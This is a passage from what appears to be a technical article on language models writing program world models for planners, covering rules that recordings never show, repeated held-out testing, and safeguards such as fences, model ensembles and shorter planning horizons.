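The right-hand side is linear in the unknowns 2p, 2q and the bracketed term, so ordinary least squares can estimate them from the landing points in about three lines of code. Aguilar Martín found that this fit came within 0.1 of the true centre and radius on 12 of 20 samples.

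The fit had an advantage, because whoever wrote it already knew that the region was a circle. Aguilar Martín therefore gave GPT-5.4 some of the same information:

| What the text revealed about the patches | Correct programs |
|---|---|
| Everything | 20 of 20 |
| Shape and centres, but not the radius | 20 of 20 |
| Shape only | 0 of 20 |

When given the centres, the model found the radius exactly, but the true radius was 1, so rounding a rough estimate would have been enough. When the model was given only the shape, most of its programs put a tiny region around the recorded contacts. Some of these failures were unavoidable because many samples contained no contact with the farther patch. But a program that got only the nearer patch right would still have matched about half of the true area, and the best program matched only 13 per cent.

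GPT-5.4 still failed when it had better evidence. Aguilar Martín started the probe from points around the nearer patch, so that the contacts covered 185 degrees of its edge instead of 111. The least-squares fit then worked on all 20 samples, but GPT-5.4 found the region on none of them, with or without the shape. Square patches, a larger repair budget and a hint about which position triggers the rule didn't help either. Letting the probe come to rest inside the patch gave 11 times as many steps showing the rule, but this didn't help.

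The language models had to locate a region from a list of coordinates, a numerical task, without running any code. Each repair request included the current program and its failures but no record of earlier attempts. In one cart run, Claude Sonnet wrote walls at both 8 and −8, removed both after the program failed the test, and then wrote both again. It found the single wall on its fifth repair. These experiments can't distinguish a weakness in inferring rules from the effects of lacking tools and memory.

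They also used models from early 2026, and newer ones have done well on a related task. In Rodionov's ARC-AGI-3 experiments, agents running GPT-5.6 Sol finished all 183 levels of games whose rules they had to discover by acting. Those agents could choose their own actions and run Python, so their success doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol would find the tiebreak in a list of failed tests. But it is a good reason not to assume that current coding agents share GPT-5.4's failures.

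### Rules that the sample never shows

If no recorded play-through triggers a rule, programs with and without it return the same output for every recorded input. They therefore get the same transition accuracy, likelihood and any other score computed from those outputs, so such scores cannot guide a repair loop to the correct program, however capable the learner is. The basis for choosing that program has to come from the rules text or the learner's prior assumptions. A preference for simple programs would favour the one without the rule, because it is shorter.

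A language model's prior expectations can help it fill in a missing rule, but can also lead it to add a false one. When the pendulum had a stop only at 1.4 radians, Claude Sonnet wrote stops at both 1.4 and −1.4. The test rejected the program when the sample included swings beyond −1.4, but a program with the same two stops got a perfect score on a sample without such swings.

In some environments, no amount of random play can show whether a model is correct. Aguilar Martín replaced the patches with a sticky band from x = 5 to x = 6 that stretched across the whole plane. A probe that would land in the band stays where it was, so a probe that starts to the left of the band can't get past 5. In 19 of 20 runs, GPT-5.4 wrote a program that blocks everything beyond 5, which matches every recording such a probe can produce. The error is harmless for a planner that starts on the left, because it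 can't get past 5 in the real environment or in its simulations, but it would matter if someone later started a probe on the far side.

### Why each repair needs new tests

Aguilar Martín measured how often programs fit their recordings instead of the environment by running 1,034 programs from the continuous experiments on 40 new play-throughs each. Of the 650 programs with a perfect score on their own recordings, 40 failed the new test. For 35 of them, the original recordings had missed the obstacle altogether. Four others used a patch that reproduced the recorded contacts but didn't capture the obstacle's shape, and one had an invented stop that the new play-throughs happened to reach.

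The other three programs with invented stops passed the new test and then another 100 play-throughs. Aguilar Martín showed they were wrong by comparing each program with the true dynamics on a grid of states and actions.

A test stays held out for only one round of repair, because its games become repair data once its failures go back to the language model. The next version needs new games, but the tester should keep the old ones too. In the army experiment with batches of 120 games, the loop tested each version only on the latest batch, which gave a program without the tiebreak up to a 28 per cent chance of acceptance. If the loop had also tested each version on every earlier game, such a program could have passed only if the tiebreak had not come up in any game so far. The chance of that is at most 4.6 per cent, because the tiebreak would have to be absent from the first batch.

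The certificate for random games needs a small correction when there are several rounds. Suppose the loop allows at most K rounds, with N new games in each. A version with an error mass above ε passes its own round with probability at most e^(−εN), so the chance that any such version passes is at most K times that. Setting this equal to δ gives

μ ≤ ln(K/δ) / N.

With seven rounds of 300 new games each, the upper bound on the model's error mass at 95 per cent confidence is 1.6 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for a single test of 300 games. Lowering the seven-round bound to 1 per cent requires 495 games per round.

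### Completing the rules text

A language model can use failed examples to write general programs when it already has the information it needs. Pereira and colleagues repaired planning heuristics on small training tasks, and the repaired heuristics kept the required property on nearly all of the much larger test tasks. Their repair prompt included the domain's rules, a definition of the property, and every earlier attempt with the reason it failed. The counterexample showed where the heuristic failed, but the model didn't have to infer an unknown rule from it.

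Pereira and colleagues' checker also searched systematically for violations. Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis is an established method that combines such a checker with a program that learns from the checker's counterexamples. If the checker examines every case and finds no counterexample, then none exists. Their checker didn't always finish, because it had a time limit of 30 seconds per task.

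The most dependable repair for a missing rule is to add it to the text. When a repair loop stalls, the remaining failures can help a person see what to add. In nine of the 12 corrected army-game runs, every remaining failure was a game that ended at the move limit with unequal armies. The program predicted a draw in these games, but the record showed a win. Someone who sorts the failures by how the game ended could spot that pattern quickly, check the rulebook and add one sentence.

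The description of the program's interface may also need correcting. Aguilar Martín renamed the `observation` parameter, which removed the name clash that kept crashing the inference functions.

The text doesn't have to contain every number. In the patch experiments, GPT-5.4 worked out the radius from the shape and the centres. A fitting routine can also find the numbers. When Aguilar Martín gave such a routine the cart's equations and the form of the wall rule, it recovered the wall's position of 8 exactly from four recorded contacts, and the planner lost nothing by using the resulting model. Without any contacts, the routine produced a model with no wall, which also passed the test.

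If nobody knows the rules, the tester can only propose a rule that explains the failures. That rule might be as narrow as the first correction for the cart, so the tester should try new actions that could contradict it, such as driving the cart into the wall at full speed.

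## Limiting the planner when errors may remain

A program can pass every test and still lack a rule, so it is worth limiting what a planner can do with it. The cart, with its small reward on the left and its large one on the right, is useful for comparing ways to do this. Suppose its program omits an obstacle at 8, either a wall, which stops the cart, or a cliff, which ends the episode. Aguilar Martín tested only obstacles that stop the agent, so the cliff figures below were calculated from the cart's equations.

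### Stopping at the first wrong prediction

Rodionov gave one group of ARC-AGI-3 agents several tools, including a plan executor. It takes a sequence of actions and uses the program to predict the next picture and the game's status. It then carries out one action and compares the result with the prediction. If they match, it goes on to the next action; if they differ in any way, it drops the rest of the plan. No prompt mentioned this tool, so the experiments don't show how much it helps.

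The check uses no extra actions, but the agent has to observe each result before it acts again. A comparison that is too strict also stops sound plans, for instance when the program draws an irrelevant detail incorrectly.

Stopping helps only if something changes before the next plan, such as a coding agent correcting its program. The cart's planner already made a new plan after every step but always used the same program, so the cart pushed against the wall for the rest of the episode.

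The check comes too late to keep the cart from going over the cliff. Under full thrust from 0, the cart passes 8 on its 26th step. The program predicts the first 25 steps correctly, and its first wrong prediction is the fall itself. To stay on the track, the cart has to start braking after 20 steps at the latest, when it is at 5.2 and can still stop at 7.7. After 21 steps, even full reverse thrust can't stop it before 8. A stricter comparison wouldn't help, because every prediction is still correct when the last chance to brake passes.

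In ARC-AGI-3, such a fall wastes only the actions spent on the attempt because the level restarts, but a real machine may not get another attempt.

### Fencing off surprises

A planner can also remember where the program was wrong. Aguilar Martín tested a method that works like this:

1. After each real step, compare the observed state with the predicted one.
2. If they differ, record the position that the program wrongly predicted. This point becomes a fence.
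3. When simulating a plan, cut it off at the first step that passes within a distance ε of a fence (0.25 on the cart). Rewards before the cut still count, and later ones don't.
4. Choose the plan with the highest remaining reward. If plans tie, prefer the one that ends farthest from the nearest fence.

The wrongly predicted position lies behind the wall, where the cart can't go, so the fence doesn't block any route the cart could take. The fence applies at every speed. When a fence applied only to one combination of position and speed, the search found plans that crossed the same place at a different speed. Until an outcome first differs from the prediction, the planner behaves exactly as it would without the method.

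On the cart and the pendulum, one contact was enough to turn the planner back towards the small reward at every obstacle position tested, because all plans for the large reward have to cross the fence. With the wall at 8, the contact came after about 25 of the 80 steps, and the play cost fell from 1.03 to 0.70. The remaining 0.70 comes from the time lost driving to the wall and back. With the wall at 10, the planner earned 3.88 instead of 0.94, still far below the 17.77 it earns with the true rules.

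On the plane with sticky patches, one fence blocks only part of a patch's edge, and the planner can run into the edge again further along. The number of fences this can take is limited by a packing number, the largest number of points that fit on the boundary with every two more than ε apart. For ε = 0.5:

| Boundary | Most fences needed |
|---|---|
| A point on a track | 1 |
| The edge of a patch with radius 1 | 12 |
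| A straight edge 10 units long | 20 |
| A flat surface of 10 × 10 units | at least 400 |

For a boundary with *p* dimensions and diameter D, the limit grows in proportion to (2D/ε)ᵖ. Halving ε therefore doubles the limit for an edge (*p* = 1) and quadruples it for a surface (*p* = 2).

The limit counts only fences in new places, and the planner can hit the same place repeatedly. Aguilar Martín ran 20 episodes for each of three arrangements of the two patches:

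| Patches | Play cost without fences | Play cost with fences | Episodes that ended stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 1.006 | 0.257 | 0 of 20 |
| Middle | 1.006 | 0.541 | 2 of 20 |
| Far | 1.006 | 0.862 | 7 of 20 |

No episode had more than six fences in distinct places, but two episodes recorded 28 contacts each. The tie-break rule causes these repeated contacts. When the probe stands against a patch with a fence just ahead, every plan is cut off at its first step, so the planner picks the plan that takes the simulated probe farthest from the fence. On a track, the probe can only get farther from the fence by turning back, but on a plane, pushing through the patch can take the simulated probe as far from the fence as backing away does. Aguilar Martín suggests that the rule should also use the direction out of the patch, but has not tested this.

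At a cliff, the contact that creates the fence also ends the episode, so the fence can help only in later episodes, and only if the planner keeps it. On the track, this means one fall. Along a cliff edge 10 units long, it could mean 20 falls in different places, and more if some happen close together.

Fences also help only when an error keeps occurring in the same place. In the army game, a planner could fence off the final position where the missing tiebreak led to an unexpected result, but the next game would almost certainly end in a different position, which the fence would not cover.

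### Planning with several models

A fence can be added only after at least one mistake in the true environment. A planner with several models can get a warning earlier, because the models may predict different outcomes for an action before the planner tries it.

The best-known version comes from work on neural networks. In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) wanted to find good behaviour using a fixed set of recordings, without further access to the environment. They trained four networks on the same recordings, with different starting weights. For each state and action, they measured the largest distance between any two networks' predictions. If this distance exceeded a threshold, they treated the outcome as unknown and replaced it with an extra state called HALT. The agent can never leave HALT and receives a large negative reward at every step there. They then planned in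 this pessimistic model.

The method has a guarantee. Suppose rewards lie between −R and R, each step counts γ times as much as the one before, and the model knows how episodes start. Suppose also that the predicted probabilities are wrong by at most α wherever the model doesn't switch to HALT. Then for any policy,

value in the pessimistic model ≤ true value + 2γR·α / (1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and α = 0.001, the model overestimates a policy's value by at most 19.8, where the highest possible value is 100. With α = 0, it never overestimates a policy's value.

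In tests on simulated robots, planning without HALT worked well at first but often collapsed after a few hundred rounds of improvement, whereas performance with HALT kept rising almost steadily. However, HALT also keeps the planner from using what the recordings don't cover. On Half-cheetah, the method reached a return of 6,028 with recordings of a partly trained controller and 2,698 with recordings of random actions.

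*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still calls this the canonical method of its kind. Variants differ in how they treat doubtful steps. MOPO, which *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares with this method, continues the simulation but subtracts a penalty from the reward. The method in *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends the simulation at the doubtful step and gives no further reward, which deters the planner only if continuing would have earned more reward.

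*Analytic Planning under Uncertainty with Moment Closure* (Sharma and Precup, 2026) merges the models' predictions into one distribution, which widens when the models disagree. If two models predict positions 5 and 7, each with a variance of 1, the merged distribution has a mean of 6 and a variance of 2. Near a cliff, a wider distribution puts more probability on falling, so the action looks worse even though the method adds no explicit penalty.

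The opposite approach is to trust whichever model predicts the highest reward. Pacchiano, Ball and colleagues (2020) found in *Towards Tractable Optimism in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that this can lead an agent to keep exploiting the least accurate models.

These studies all use neural networks, but the method also works for programs. Suppose four programs for the cart agree on everything except the obstacle at 8, which only one of them includes. Over 40 steps, the three programs without the obstacle predict a return of 8.31 for driving right, and the fourth predicts almost nothing. All four predict 5.70 for driving left. Nagabandi, Konoglie and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Dynamics Models for Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, average the predicted rewards over all models. Here that gives 6.2 for driving right, so the cart still heads for the obstacle. If the planner instead cuts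 a plan off where any two programs disagree, one correct program out of four is enough to keep the cart from heading there. This protects against the cliff as well as the wall, because the planner cuts the plan off before the cart reaches either one.

Each prediction then takes four program runs instead of one. An invented rule in a single program can also do harm. If one of the four had an imaginary wall at −4, the planner would give up the reward on the left, which it can reach.

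As in differential testing, the main weakness is an omission that all the programs share. The planner then gets no warning, and α in the guarantee is as large as it can be. There is a 63 per cent chance that 40 random play-throughs all miss the wall at 8, and four programs written from them would then probably all lack it. Giving each program its own 40 play-throughs lowers the chance that every sample misses the wall to 16 per cent, but the chance is the same for a single program written from all 160. Using several programs helps when they generalise differently from the same play-throughs, but it doesn't make up for evidence missing from those play-throughs.

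### Looking less far ahead

The remaining option is to search less. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, showed that a planner with an imperfect model can do better if it looks less far ahead than the task requires. Let T be the task's horizon and H the planner's, both defined as 1/(1 − γ) for their own discount factors, and let R be the highest reward per step. If the model's transition probabilities come from *n* samples of every state and action, then with probability at least 1 − δ the planner loses at most

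R · [(T − H) + 2H² · √(ln(2·S·A·Π/δ) / 2n)].

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and Π is the number of policies that could be optimal at horizon H for some transition probabilities. The term T − H is the loss from ignoring later rewards. The other term is the loss from errors in the model. It grows with the square of the horizon and shrinks with more data.

If the square root equals 0.01, the bound is lowest at H = 25. Four times as much data halves the root and raises the best horizon to 50. These figures treat Π as fixed, although it grows with H. The bound is too loose to set H in practice, but in experiments on 1,000 small random tasks, the best horizon was also often shorter than the task's and grew with the amount of data.

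Later work refines this result. *POMRL* (Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues, 2022) shows that data from similar tasks can justify a longer horizon. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2024) finds that a short horizon does little harm when actions hardly affect what happens next, and that it may help most when the agent can't see the full state. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) sets a separate horizon for each state, based on the model's accumulated error around that state.

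*HaM-World* (2026) varied only the planner's horizon, keeping the trained model fixed. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks. At 20 steps, returns on three of them were 9 to 86 per cent lower than at the usual setting of 6, and planning took at least three times as long. This fits Dream-MPC's suggestion that short horizons limit exploitation.

These results mostly concern errors that build up from step to step. The cart's program makes no error before the obstacle, so the planner's choice depends on whether its horizon reaches the false reward. A horizon of 40 steps does, and the planner drives right. With 30 steps, the program predicts a return of about 2.7 for driving left and 0.1 for driving right, so the planner goes left and avoids the wall or the cliff, although the program contains neither.

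But nobody would know to choose 30 without knowing about the obstacle. If the track were clear, the planner would lose about 30 of the 48 points it could earn in an episode by driving right. Weakening the search also lowers the score. The cross-entropy planner, which mostly failed to find the false rewards, earned only 15.4 to 16.5 on the pendulum even with the true rules, compared with 20.1 for the planner that searched further.

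A very short horizon can also be dangerous, even when the program is correct. Suppose the program includes the cliff, and the planner is driving right at full thrust towards a reward just before the edge. If it looks only five steps ahead, the cliff doesn't appear in its simulations until it has driven for 21 steps, one step after its last chance to brake.
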